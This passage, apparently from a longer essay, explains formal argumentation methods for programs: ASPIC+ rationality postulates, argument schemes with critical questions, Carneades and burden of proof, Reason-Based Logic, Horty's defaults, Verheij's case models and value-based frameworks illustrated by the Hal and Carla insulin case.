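Rules that look harmless can still lead a program to contradict itself. In Caminada and Amgoud (2007), *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, the standard example is a man called John who wears a ring and often goes to nightclubs. Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, works through a version with four rules:

- Wears a ring ⇒ Married
- Goes to nightclubs ⇒ Bachelor
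- Married → Has a spouse
- Bachelor → Has no spouse

A program can build an argument that John has a spouse and another that he has none. Both end with a strict rule, so under the definition of rebutting given above, neither can attack the other. "Married" and "Bachelor" do not attack each other either, because the program has no information that one excludes the other. With no attacks, the program accepts everything, including both that John has a spouse and that he has none.

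A natural response is to allow attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule whenever the argument used a defeasible rule earlier. The two arguments about the spouse then attack each other, and under grounded semantics the program accepts neither. But it still accepts both that John is married and that he is a bachelor. It also does not conclude that he has a spouse, although this follows without exception from his being married.

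Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements that rule out such results. Direct consistency means that the accepted conclusions don't contradict each other. Closure means that anything that follows from them by strict rules is also accepted. Indirect consistency means that applying the strict rules to them doesn't produce a contradiction. Caminada and Amgoud found that several published systems broke these requirements, including defeasible logic programming and an early version of ASPIC that they had worked on themselves.

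Adding the contrapositive of each strict rule fixes the problem. If every married person has a spouse, then a person without a spouse is not married, and if no bachelor has a spouse, then a person with a spouse is not a bachelor. The program can now reason from the ring that John is married, so he has a spouse, so he is not a bachelor. This rebuts the defeasible step from nightclubs to "Bachelor". The argument from nightclubs leads in the same way to "Not married", which rebuts the step from the ring to "Married". Under grounded semantics, the program accepts only that John wears a ring and goes to nightclubs. Preferred semantics gives two consistent extensions, one in which he is married with a spouse and one in which he is a bachelor without one.

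The same repair would be wrong for defeasible rules. Men usually have no beard, but it does not follow that people with a beard are usually not men. This is one reason Modgil and Prakken keep defeasible rules separate instead of writing them as ordinary logical implications with a hidden premise that everything is normal.

They also proved that an ASPIC+ system meets the requirements if its strict rules include their reversed forms, its axioms are consistent, and its ranking of arguments satisfies some reasonable conditions, as rankings based on the last-link and weakest-link principles do. A designer who meets these conditions doesn't have to check each case for contradictions. However, the conditions don't always prevent a conflict from affecting unrelated conclusions. If the strict rules include all of classical logic, in which a contradiction implies anything, a program can combine the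 neighbour's and the shopkeeper's conflicting testimony into an argument that it did not rain that day. Under grounded semantics this argument is undecided, but that is enough to stop the program from accepting an unrelated weather report. Caminada treats freedom from such interference as a separate requirement.

Caminada argues that a designer can treat a rule as strict by leaving out exceptions that do not matter in the setting, even though almost any rule has an exception if one looks hard enough. For example, a budget that covers two products but not a third is a strict constraint in a business meeting, even though someone could get around it by stealing. This is reasonable for budgets, but in an ethical or legal system, users cannot argue for an exception to a rule labelled strict, so designers should reserve the label for definitions and arithmetic.

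### Argument schemes and their critical questions

Designers can base some defeasible rules on argument schemes instead of inventing them all. An argument scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument, together with critical questions that expose how such an argument can fail. According to Yu and colleagues, these schemes were originally a tool for teaching critical thinking, and in 2008 the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors listed 65 basic ones.

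The alibi witness fits the scheme of argument from position to know, in which we conclude that a claim is true because someone in a position to know asserts it. The critical questions are whether the person is in a position to know, whether they asserted the claim, and whether they are honest. Modgil and Prakken turn the scheme into a defeasible rule and the questions into pointers to counterarguments. Answering "no" to either of the first two questions undermines a premise, while answering "no" to the third undercuts the rule. For example, discovering that the witness is the suspect's partner may undercut the rule.

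Argument from expert opinion has more questions. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give Walton's version: a source is an expert in a field that contains a certain claim, and the source asserts that the claim is true, so it is plausibly true. Suppose an engineer testifies that the suspect's phone was near the scene at nine. The scheme becomes a rule:

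e: The engineer is an expert on phone networks, The engineer asserts that the phone was near the scene ⇒ The phone was near the scene

Each of Walton's six questions then leads to an attack. The objections here are invented, and a designer could translate some of the questions differently.

| Critical question | Possible objection | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is she an expert in the relevant field? | She is trained only in repairing handsets | Undermines the premise about her expertise |
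| Does her testimony imply the claim? | She said only that the phone used a mast that also covers the suspect's home | Undermines the premise about her assertion |
| How credible is she as an expert? | She failed her last two proficiency tests | Undercuts e |
| Is she reliable? | The police pay her a bonus for each conviction | Undercuts e |
| Does evidence support the claim? | She never looked at the network's records | Undercuts e |
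| Is the claim consistent with what other experts say? | A second engineer says the phone was not near the scene | Rebuts the conclusion |

A program can use these questions to look for counterarguments one at a time. Suppose it starts with reliability and then turns to other experts:

1. The two premises and rule e give an argument X that the phone was near the scene. Nothing attacks X, so X is in.
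2. The defence asks whether the engineer is reliable and finds out about the bonus. It adds a rule u, "Bonus ⇒ Not e", which gives an argument Y that undercuts X. Y is in and X is out. The program no longer accepts that the phone was near the scene.
3. The prosecution shows that the police had abolished the bonus before the engineer took the case, and adds the rule "Bonus abolished ⇒ Not u". This gives an argument Z that undercuts Y. Z is in, Y is out and X is in again.
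4. The defence asks whether other experts agree and calls the second engineer. His testimony fits the same scheme and gives an argument W that the phone was not near the scene. X and W rebut each other. Without a priority, both are undecided under grounded semantics. If the designer ranks X higher, perhaps because only the first engineer examined the records, X defeats W and is in.

Modgil and Prakken give each use of a scheme its own name, so an objection to the first engineer's testimony does not affect the second's. The same six questions can be asked about the second engineer's testimony and about that of any expert who testifies about the bonus.

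This is much closer to what a critical thinker does than the bare instruction to look for counterarguments. But even if X survives every question, it shows only where the phone was. To conclude that the suspect was there too, the program needs another rule, that people usually carry their own phones. That rule has exceptions that the six questions about experts don't cover, such as the possibility that he lent his phone to his brother.

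### Who has to answer the question?

In step 2, asking about reliability had no effect until the defence found the bonus. This policy seems fair to the engineer, but it would be too lenient if nobody had shown that she examined any evidence. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what a critical question does. On one, asking the question suspends the argument until its proponent answers. On the other, the question has no effect until the asker supports it with evidence.

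Their model, named after the Greek sceptic Carneades, allows for both by assigning each critical question to a type of premise:

| Type of premise | In argument from expert opinion | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The source is an expert in the field; the source asserts the claim | The proponent must support it | The proponent must support it |
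| Assumption | The expert is credible; the claim rests on evidence | It holds without support | The proponent must support it |
| Exception | The expert is unreliable; other experts disagree | The opponent must support it | The opponent must support it |

Gordon and colleagues justify these choices by what people can reasonably prove. Experts are usually credible and usually have evidence, so a listener can assume both until someone asks. Unreliability is an exception because an opponent can point to a past mistake more easily than an expert can prove that she never made one. A designer who finds this too favourable to experts can make reliability an assumption instead, which the expert would have to defend whenever anyone asked.

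The choice of premise type can also change the outcome. If disagreement among experts counts as an exception, evidence that a second expert disagrees cancels the first expert's argument. If the second opinion counts as a rebuttal, as in the phone example, the first expert's argument can still prevail if it has higher priority. An exception therefore seems too strong when the dissenting expert is much less qualified.

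Carneades also records the state of the discussion. A participant may have stated a claim, questioned it, or had it accepted or rejected. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold, and the program accepts a claim if the arguments for and against it meet a proof standard. Gordon and colleagues define three:

- Scintilla of evidence: there is at least one defensible argument for the claim.
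- Best argument: some defensible argument for the claim has priority over every defensible argument against it.
- Dialectical validity: there is a defensible argument for the claim and none against it.

All three look at single arguments. None of them lets several weak reasons together outweigh a strong one, which requires a method of weighing.

Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof, and Carneades can represent both. The burden of production is the duty to supply enough evidence to raise an issue at all. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the issue unsettled. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a murder trial under the California Penal Code:

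1. The prosecution argues that the defendant killed with malice, and the defence accepts both points. The charge of murder is acceptable.
2. The defence pleads self-defence, which is an exception, and calls a witness who says the victim attacked with a knife. This meets the burden of production. The program now accepts self-defence and no longer accepts the charge.
3. The prosecution calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away. There is now one argument for self-defence and one against, and nobody has ranked them.

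In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of persuasion on this point too. The program therefore keeps accepting self-defence, and the charge fails, unless the best argument against self-defence outranks the best argument for it. In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant would have to persuade the court, so his plea of self-defence would fail if the two arguments were equally strong. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal trial but later lost a civil case about the same killing.

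A tie between two witnesses, which Dung's framework left open, now has a definite result that depends on who had to prove what. However, the 2007 model does not allow circular arguments, so it cannot represent some disputes that Dung's framework can, such as the three witnesses who accuse each other of lying. Gordon and colleagues also do not claim that their standards match those of real courts, and they leave "beyond a reasonable doubt" to future research. In their trial example, the jury has to decide which witness is more convincing.

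### Who writes the rules?

One objection is that people do most of the thinking before the program starts. For example, somebody decided that illness excuses snoring and that an engineer's testimony counts as expert opinion. Gordon and colleagues explicitly leave aside how to design a good scheme. Atkinson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no system of legal argument was yet in everyday use. They blamed this partly on the legal profession's conservatism and partly on the vast amount of commonsense knowledge a realistic system would need.

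One reply is that schemes reduce the work, because a designer can write the rule for expert opinion once and use it for engineers, doctors and accountants. But the domain still needs its own rules, such as the one about what counts as misbehaviour in a library. In *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology to ASPIC+*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon link ASPIC+ to ANGELIC, a method for acquiring and organising the knowledge of a domain such as a field of law. They hope this will make working applications easier to build, and they include a program that helps a user prepare arguments. A good method makes the rules easier to write and check, but experts still have to supply them.

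Atkinson and colleagues placed more hope in argument mining, in which software finds arguments in ordinary text and converts them into a form that a program can process. This addresses the problem of recognition as well as the labour of writing. Argument mining is difficult because people leave out much of what they mean. Van Eemeren and Verheij point out that logical analysis alone often cannot recover an unexpressed premise, and that one must also use the context to see what the speaker is committed to. A lawyer who says "his phone was there" probably means, without saying so, that the suspect was there too.

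Misidentifying an argument's scheme also changes which questions the program asks. If it treats the engineer as an ordinary witness, it will ask whether she is honest and was in a position to know, but may never ask whether she looked at the records. Language models are much better at reading such texts than the software of 2017, and Yu and colleagues suggest that chatbots could put critical questions to their users. A person should still check which scheme the program has chosen, because a flawed argument can pass every question meant for a different scheme.

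## How can a program weigh reasons for and against the same conclusion?

ASPIC+ and Carneades settle a conflict by comparing one argument with another, but many decisions require considering several reasons together. Hage and Verheij's *Reason-Based Logic* (1994) gives the example of an official who has to decide whether a job offer is "suitable" under unemployment benefit law. The work resembles the person's old job and pays better, which is a reason to call it suitable, but it requires more than three hours of travelling, which is a reason not to. Both facts remain relevant, so the official has to weigh them.

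Undercutting removes a reason before any weighing. In one of the 103 cases that Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) collected for *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. Respect for autonomy would normally make the refusal a reason not to treat. But this refusal is not an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains. If the patient were thinking clearly, both reasons would stand and the doctor would have to weigh them.

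Many philosophers think that weighing explains how reasons work in general. On this view, each reason has a metaphorical weight, and the option with the greater weight wins. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, argue that this leaves out too much. They point out that one reason can weaken another without undercutting it. Suppose Eric and Susan see an animal in the distance, and Eric says it is a bird while Susan says it is not. If Rachael then says that Eric has poor eyesight, his word still counts, but perhaps less than Susan's.

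A program also has to work out which reasons apply and which options conflict before it weighs the reasons. For example, someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and then sees Max drowning in a canal has to establish that there isn't time to do both before comparing the two duties.

### From rules to reasons

Hage and Verheij distinguish rules from statements. The statement "all thieves are punishable" is false if even one thief's crime is too old to prosecute. The rule that thieves are punishable remains valid, although the court does not apply it to that thief. In Reason-Based Logic, applying a rule therefore produces only a reason, and the program weighs the reasons afterwards.

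Suppose that Peter is a thief, and that there is a valid rule that courts ought to punish thieves. The program reasons as follows:

1. Peter meets the condition of the rule and nothing excludes the rule, so it is applicable.
2. This is a reason to apply the rule. There is no reason against applying it, so the rule applies.
3. The fact that Peter is a thief is now a reason to punish him.
4. The program collects all the reasons for and against punishing him. If the reasons for outweigh those against, it concludes that the court ought to punish him. If the reasons against outweigh those for, it concludes that the court ought not to.

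Here there is only one reason, so it wins. Now suppose that Peter also had a difficult youth, and that another rule makes this a reason not to punish him. The program draws no conclusion until someone adds information about the weights, such as:

Outweighs({difficult youth}, {thief}, punish)

A difficult youth therefore outweighs theft on the question of punishment, so the program can now conclude that the court ought not to punish Peter.

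Any set of reasons outweighs an empty set, so even a weak reason wins if nobody has entered a reason against it. If a designer includes a rule that nervous behaviour is a reason to think someone guilty, the program will declare a nervous suspect guilty unless there is a reason against that conclusion. For a criminal court, the designer would have to represent the presumption of innocence as a reason against guilt.

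### Reasons to disregard a reason

The philosopher Joseph Raz defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for some other reason. For example, a judge may believe a confession and still have to disregard it because the police obtained it unlawfully. This applies however convincing the confession is, even though no stronger evidence outweighs it.

A dissertation chapter by Verheij, also called *Reason-Based Logic*, applies the idea to beliefs. In its example, Mary and John are planning a picnic. The national weather report predicts rain, but they exclude it because it is unreliable for their district. John's father, a farmer for more than twenty years, also expects rain, but the morning sky is cloudless. Mary and John weigh these two reasons and decide that the cloudless sky is the stronger one. If the national report had been reliable, it would have counted along with the father's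 opinion, and the two together might have outweighed the sky.

Exclusion also explains why legal rules often seem to settle cases without weighing. Hage and Verheij imagine a town that bans religious processions on working days to keep traffic moving, in a country whose constitution protects religious practice. If the constitution grants an absolute right, that right excludes the ban and the procession may go ahead. If it states only a general principle, the ban probably excludes the principle, especially since the town allows processions on other days. If there is no ban, religious freedom is a reason for allowing the procession and traffic flow is a reason against it, and someone has to weigh them. Hage and Verheij conclude that legal rules and principles differ only in degree, according to how many conflicting rules they exclude.

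There can also be ordinary reasons against applying a rule. In an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, a railway station forbids sleeping to stop people from spending the night there. An old lady who is meeting a friend dozes off because the train is late. Applying the rule to her would go against its purpose, and the program weighs this against the fact that she was asleep. If the reason against applying the rule is stronger, the program does not apply it, so it has no reason to conclude that she did something forbidden. The result could differ in an area of law where predictability matters more than fairness.

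### Reasons as defaults with priorities

In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) builds a theory of reasons on default logic, the kind of logic that Reiter proposed for birds and penguins. A reason is the premise of a default rule, and some defaults have priority over others. A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner might rely on. Horty evaluates each default relative to a scenario and the known facts:

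- A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- It is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is defeated if a triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, together with the facts, implies the opposite.
- It is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

Leaving aside defaults that support each other in a circle, a scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it.

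Take the conflict between Emma and Max. The facts are that you promised to meet Emma, that Max is drowning, and that you cannot both meet her and rescue him. There are two defaults, and δ₂ has priority over δ₁:

- δ₁: You promised to meet Emma → Meet Emma
- δ₂: Max is drowning → Rescue Max

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ |
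| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none |
| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none |

Only the set {δ₂} contains exactly the defaults that are binding given that set, so you ought to rescue Max. The promise is still a reason because δ₁ is triggered, which may explain why you owe Emma an apology.

If neither default had priority, perhaps because you had promised to meet two friends for lunch at the same time, {δ₁} and {δ₂} would both be acceptable. A program would then need to choose between credulous and sceptical acceptance, as it does when a Dung framework has two preferred extensions.

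### When reasons combine

Nair and Horty list the combination of reasons, or accrual, among the topics that Pollock's and Horty's theories treat inadequately or not at all. Hage and Verheij explain the difficulty with another version of Peter, who is now a murderer with a difficult youth and no earlier offences. Someone might hold that neither mitigating fact is enough to spare him punishment but that the two together are. A ranking of the three rules cannot express this, because the rule about murder has to rank above each of the others. Reason-Based Logic can express it because it compares sets of reasons:

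Outweighs({murderer}, {difficult youth}, punish)

Outweighs({murderer}, {first offender}, punish)

Outweighs({difficult youth, first offender}, {murderer}, punish)

A designer who uses ranked rules could add a rule with both mitigating facts in its condition and give it the highest priority. Hage and Verheij find this as undesirable as listing all the exceptions to a rule in its condition. The number of rules can also grow quickly, since ten reasons have 1,023 combinations. But their own method, which compares sets of reasons, has a similar problem. Five reasons on each side form 31 non-empty sets for and 31 against, so a designer might need to make 961 comparisons. Hage and Verheij suggest reducing this work with a general rule that if one set of reasons outweighs another, this is a reason to think that a larger set containing the first also outweighs it.

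DF-QuAD, the gradual semantics from the alibi example, combines reasons automatically. If the murder has a strength of 0.7 and each mitigating fact has a strength of 0.5, the murder is stronger than either fact alone, but the two facts together have a strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is more than 0.7.

Two reasons against an action can sometimes combine into a reason for it. In an example from Henry Prakken, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go, because the rain cools the runner. DF-QuAD cannot derive this from the two separate reasons, because adding a reason never lowers the combined strength of its side. In Reason-Based Logic, the designer can add a rule that heat and rain together are a reason to jog, and specify that this reason outweighs the two separate reasons against jogging.

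The two accounts of Reason-Based Logic differ on a milder version of the example. Suppose a training plan is a reason to jog. Heat or rain alone outweighs the plan, but the plan outweighs the two together. In the 1994 account, the program compares only the complete sets of reasons, so the runner should jog. Verheij's later chapter assumes that if some of the reasons for a conclusion already outweigh all the reasons against it, further reasons for the conclusion cannot change the result. Heat alone would then rule out jogging even when it is also raining, which contradicts the plan's outweighing the two together. The designer can avoid this contradiction by excluding the separate rules about heat and rain whenever it is both hot and wet.

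Such examples also matter in moral philosophy. Jonathan Dancy argues that because reasons change with context, moral thought does not depend on general principles, a view that is an extreme form of particularism. In an article also called *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty uses default logic to examine this argument. The jogging example suggests that Dancy's conclusion does not follow, because the rules about heat, rain and their combination are all general, even though the force of each reason depends on the weather.

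### Ranking whole cases

Verheij's later approach ranks whole situations instead of reasons. In *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, Verheij (2016) defines a case model as a finite set of cases with a preference ranking. Each case is a logically consistent description, and no two cases can both be true. The ranking covers every pair of cases and allows ties. If case A ranks at least as high as case B, and B at least as high as case C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

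An argument leads from premises φ to a conclusion ψ. Verheij defines three properties it can have:

- The argument is coherent if at least one case implies both φ and ψ.
- It is presumptively valid if some case that implies both ranks at least as high as every case that implies φ.
- It is conclusive if it is coherent and every case that implies φ also implies ψ.

Verheij illustrates these definitions with three driving examples, which he also uses in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design* (2016). The first concerns braking and has three cases, with the most preferred at the top:

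1. The car continues to drive, without an abrupt stop or careful braking.
2. There is a risk of collision, and the car stops abruptly.
3. There is a risk of collision and someone is close behind, and the car brakes carefully.

Without further information the car continues to drive, because Case 1 ranks highest. Only Cases 2 and 3 imply a risk of collision, and Case 2 ranks higher, so when there is such a risk, an abrupt stop follows presumptively. If someone is also close behind, only Case 3 implies both premises, so the car brakes carefully instead. If Case 3 ranked above Case 2, the car would brake carefully whenever there was a risk of collision, even if it did not know whether anyone was behind it.

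The model cannot handle facts that its cases leave out. Suppose the car's sensors report that nobody is close behind. Case 2 does not mention what is behind the car, so it does not imply this premise, and neither do the other cases. The argument for an abrupt stop is then not coherent, although an abrupt stop is safest when nobody is close behind. The designer can add "nobody is close behind" to Case 2, but the same problem arises with any other missing fact, such as the colour of the car in front. A program therefore has to drop irrelevant facts before it uses the model, and it needs another method to decide which facts are irrelevant.

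In another example, Verheij considers drivers who value speed and safety differently. In the first case, the car drives and maximises speed but not safety; in the second, it drives and maximises safety but not speed; in the third, it does not drive. If a driver ranks the first case above the second, the decision to drive presumptively implies that the car should maximise speed. If another driver reverses the ranking, the car should maximise safety, even though the circumstances are the same.

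If speed and safety rank equally, each conclusion follows presumptively, but the two together do not, because no case contains both. Classical logic, by contrast, always lets one join two conclusions with "and". A program that acted on each conclusion separately would try to do two incompatible things, so it should first choose one of the highest-ranked cases and then act on everything in that case.

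Verheij's speed-limit example shows how rules can emerge from cases. Areas A and B are residential and have a limit of 30 kilometres per hour. Area C also has a limit of 30, and area D has a limit of 50, but the model does not describe either as residential. Every residential case has a limit of 30, so the argument from "residential" to "30" is conclusive, and nobody has to enter that rule separately. The reverse argument, from "30" to "residential", is not even presumptively valid, because the case for area C ranks above those for A and B and does not imply that the area is residential. If a car enters a new residential area E, the program has to leave the area's name out of the premises to apply the rule, because no case includes "area E".

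### The link to probability

Verheij developed case models partly because Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from evidence, often require more numbers than people can reasonably supply. A ranking asks for less, but it can be connected to probabilities. Suppose that the cases cover every possibility and that each settles the facts in question. Give every case a positive probability, with higher probabilities for higher-ranked cases and a total of 1. The probability of ψ given φ is then:

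P(ψ | φ) = total probability of the cases that imply both φ and ψ ÷ total probability of the cases that imply φ

A coherent argument has a probability above 0, and a conclusive one has a probability of 1. In the speed example, suppose the speed and safety cases each have a probability of 0.4 and the case of not driving has 0.2. If the car drives, the probability of maximising speed is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the probability of maximising safety is also 0.5. The probability of maximising both is 0.

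A presumptively valid conclusion can still be improbable. Suppose a car detects an object on the road that has a 0.4 probability of being a plastic bag, 0.3 of being a pedestrian and 0.3 of being a cyclist. If the designer ranks these three cases by probability, the bag comes first. It then follows presumptively that the object is not a person, although the probability of a person is 0.6. If the designer had combined the pedestrian and the cyclist into one case, the opposite would follow. The definition compares single cases without adding up the lower-ranked ones, so how the designer divides the possibilities can determine the result.

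Even with a better division, probability would not be enough, because hitting a person is far worse than braking for a bag. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, therefore gives each outcome both a probability and a value. A case model uses a single ranking for both. In the braking example, Case 1 ranks first because it is the normal situation, while the ranking of speed and safety expresses what a driver values. The decision to brake depends on both, so the car's designer must decide how to combine them. Horty's theory is not connected to probability, and Nair and Horty think probabilistic reasoning seems less appropriate for questions about what one ought to do.

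### Who sets the weights?

A critic could object that all these methods rely on people to put the answer in by hand. The program concludes that Peter's difficult youth outweighs his theft only because somebody entered that as a premise. Hage and Verheij largely accept this. They write that their logic provides only "handles" for dealing with conflicts and that the approach puts a heavy burden on whoever describes the domain. But a designer can correct an explicit weight more easily than a general principle built into the logic, such as always preferring the more specific rule.

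A program can derive the weights of reasons from further reasons. Hage and Verheij describe a real case in which a small supermarket had to dismiss one of two employees, Mary or Richard. Mary had worked there longer, which was a reason to dismiss Richard, but he was better qualified, which was a reason to keep him. The judge decided that Mary was sufficiently qualified, so her seniority should count for more. Her competence was a reason to give seniority more weight, not a separate reason to dismiss Richard, and he could have challenged that weighting by showing that she was bad at the job. Horty's theory similarly lets default reasoning set the priorities between defaults.

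But arguments about weight can also conflict. In the procession example, one reason to favor the constitution over the traffic rule is that it is the higher law, while a reason to favor the traffic rule is that it is more specific. The program cannot resolve this conflict until someone specifies that being a higher law outweighs being more specific. This weight is also entered by hand, but it applies to many conflicts, and lawyers can argue about it without knowing anything about processions.

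Weights can also come from past decisions. Hage and Verheij suggest that a court's decision can be a reason to weigh the same considerations the same way in a later case, and Verheij applies case models to a series of precedents. The designer then does not have to invent the weights, but the program will repeat any mistakes the courts made.

These replies show that people can justify and challenge weights, but someone must still judge how much each reason should count. No logic can determine how much a difficult youth should count in sentencing. If a designer cannot justify a weight, Reason-Based Logic allows them to leave it out. The program then draws no conclusion from the conflicting reasons, and a person can decide. That would work in a benefits office, but not in a self-driving car about to hit something, because there is no time to wait for a person's decision.

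## What happens when sound arguments rest on different values?

Two people can agree on every reason in a case and still weigh them differently. Verheij's case models allow for this, since two drivers can rank speed and safety in opposite orders. Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in law, thought such disagreement was normal in legal and ethical disputes. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter, what the values mean and how to describe the facts.

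Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of a dispute over taxes. Some people want to raise them to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept that each policy would have its intended effect, and that equality and enterprise are both good. More evidence will not settle the dispute, because they weigh the two goods differently.

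Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to explain how disputes over values differ from disputes over facts. A belief about the past has to fit the one world that exists, so complete information should settle any disagreement about it. When we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit what we want, and reasonable people can want different futures.

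### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon adds values to Dung's framework. A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. AR and "attacks" are the arguments and attacks, as before. V is a set of values, val is a function that gives each argument the value it promotes, and P is a set of audiences. An audience is a person or group identified by how it ranks the values. Defeat now depends on the audience:

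A defeats B for audience a if and only if A attacks B and a does not prefer val(B) to val(A).

An attack succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. For example, Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. If she cares more about the holiday, the attack fails and she keeps her old car. The same attack succeeds for someone who loves cars. Given the audience's preferences, the program deletes the failed attacks and evaluates what remains as an ordinary Dung framework.

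### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from a debate between two legal scholars, Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
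|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may take the insulin, because people may use another's property to save their lives | Life | none |
| B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D: Hal need not pay, because he could have taken the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, and nobody should die of poverty | Life | C |

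Coleman's position consists of A, B and C, and Christie added D. If life outranks property, the program reasons as follows:

1. Nothing attacks D, so D is in.
2. D attacks C, and the attack succeeds because life outranks property. C is out.
3. The only attacker of B is C, so B is in.
4. B attacks A, but the attack fails because life outranks property. A is in.

The preferred extension is {A, B, D}, so Hal may take the insulin and need not pay. This audience still accepts that infringing property rights is wrong, but doesn't think this should stop Hal.

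If property outranks life, the steps are different:

1. Nothing attacks D, so D is in.
2. D attacks C, but the attack fails because property outranks life. C is in.
3. C attacks B, and both promote property, so the attack succeeds. B is out.
4. The only attacker of A is B, so A is in.

The preferred extension is {A, C, D}. Hal may still take the insulin, but his justification now depends on C, so he has to compensate Carla.

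An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. Here A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are only subjectively acceptable. Two people who disagree about whether life or property matters more can therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin and disagree only about payment.

Without values, Dung's framework gives {B, D}, so Hal is not allowed to take the insulin at all. Christie introduced D to free Hal from paying, but in this framework D defeats the conclusion both scholars shared, that Hal may take the insulin.

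### When an audience gets a single answer

Bench-Capon proved that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is not empty, if the framework contains no cycle of attacks in which all the arguments promote the same value. In a cycle with two or more values, at least one argument must attack another whose value the audience ranks higher. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once all the cycles are broken, the labelling procedure for the grounded extension finds the preferred extension quickly.

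The proof assumes that the audience ranks the values in each cycle. If someone cares equally about equality and enterprise, the two arguments about taxes defeat each other, and there are two preferred extensions. Values also don't help with the three witnesses who accuse each other of lying, because all three accusations are about matters of fact.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest, since anything else would be wishful thinking. Suppose someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life (F, which promotes life and attacks A). Compensation would let her replace the insulin, so C attacks F. If Carla has plenty of insulin (G, a fact), G defeats F for every audience. But if nobody knows how much she has, the claim that she has too little (H) and G attack each other, and each audience has two preferred extensions:

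| Ranking | If Carla has plenty of insulin | If Carla has too little |
|---|---|---|
| Life first | Hal may take it and need not pay | Hal may not take it |
| Property first | Hal may take it but must pay | Hal may take it but must pay |

Someone who puts life first can now resist A by assuming that Carla has too little. Hal's defender has to establish whether she does before trying to persuade that person, and can't just assume that she has enough.

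Checking whether an argument is objectively acceptable can take much longer than checking whether one audience would accept it, because the program may have to try every ranking of the values. Two values can be ranked in two ways, five in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and often only two.

### From values to actions

In these examples, Bench-Capon decided which value each argument promotes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later developed an argument scheme that makes the connection explicit. An argument of this kind recommends an action A and states four other things:

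- R, the situation as it stands now
- S, the situation that A would bring about
- G, a goal that S would achieve
- V, a value that achieving G would promote

In Hal's case, the current circumstances (R) are that he has no insulin and Carla has some. The action is to take hers. In the new circumstances, Hal has insulin and Carla has none. The goal is the part of this result that Hal wants, his survival, and the value is the reason he wants it, life. Walton's earlier schemes for practical reasoning included the goal but not the value, so they gave no basis for saying which of two actions was better if both would achieve the goal.

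In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney treat an argument for an action as a presumptive justification that others can challenge with critical questions. The list has grown to seventeen questions, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have the stated consequences, whether the value is legitimate, and whether other people's actions might lead to a different outcome.

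Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, apply the scheme to Hal and Carla and derive thirteen arguments. These are four of the objections:

| Proposal or claim | Critical question | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hal should take the insulin | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? | If Carla has no money to replace it, she will die |
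| Carla has no money, so Hal should not take it | Are the circumstances true? | Carla does have money |
| Hal should take it and compensate Carla | Is the action possible? | Hal has no money |
| Hal should take it and Carla should buy more | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? | Carla will lose her money, and with it some of her freedom |

A program can look for such objections in a model of the possible situations. The model records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. It also lists the actions that lead from one situation to another, and labels each step with the values it promotes or demotes. To look for side effects, the program follows the action "take the insulin" from each of the four starting situations, which differ in whether Hal and Carla each have money. It finds that Carla dies if neither of them has money.

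This version also treats Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values. The 2003 framework counted both as "life", so it could not represent someone who puts his own life above Carla's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon need the distinction because they separate what is prudent for Hal, which depends only on his own interests, from what is moral, which also depends on Carla's.

### How much of a value is at stake?

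A strict ranking of values ignores how much an action promotes or harms each value. Suppose Hal has time to reach a pharmacy, and waiting would increase his risk of death by one in a million. Taking Carla's insulin would still promote life, so an audience that puts life first would let him break into her house.

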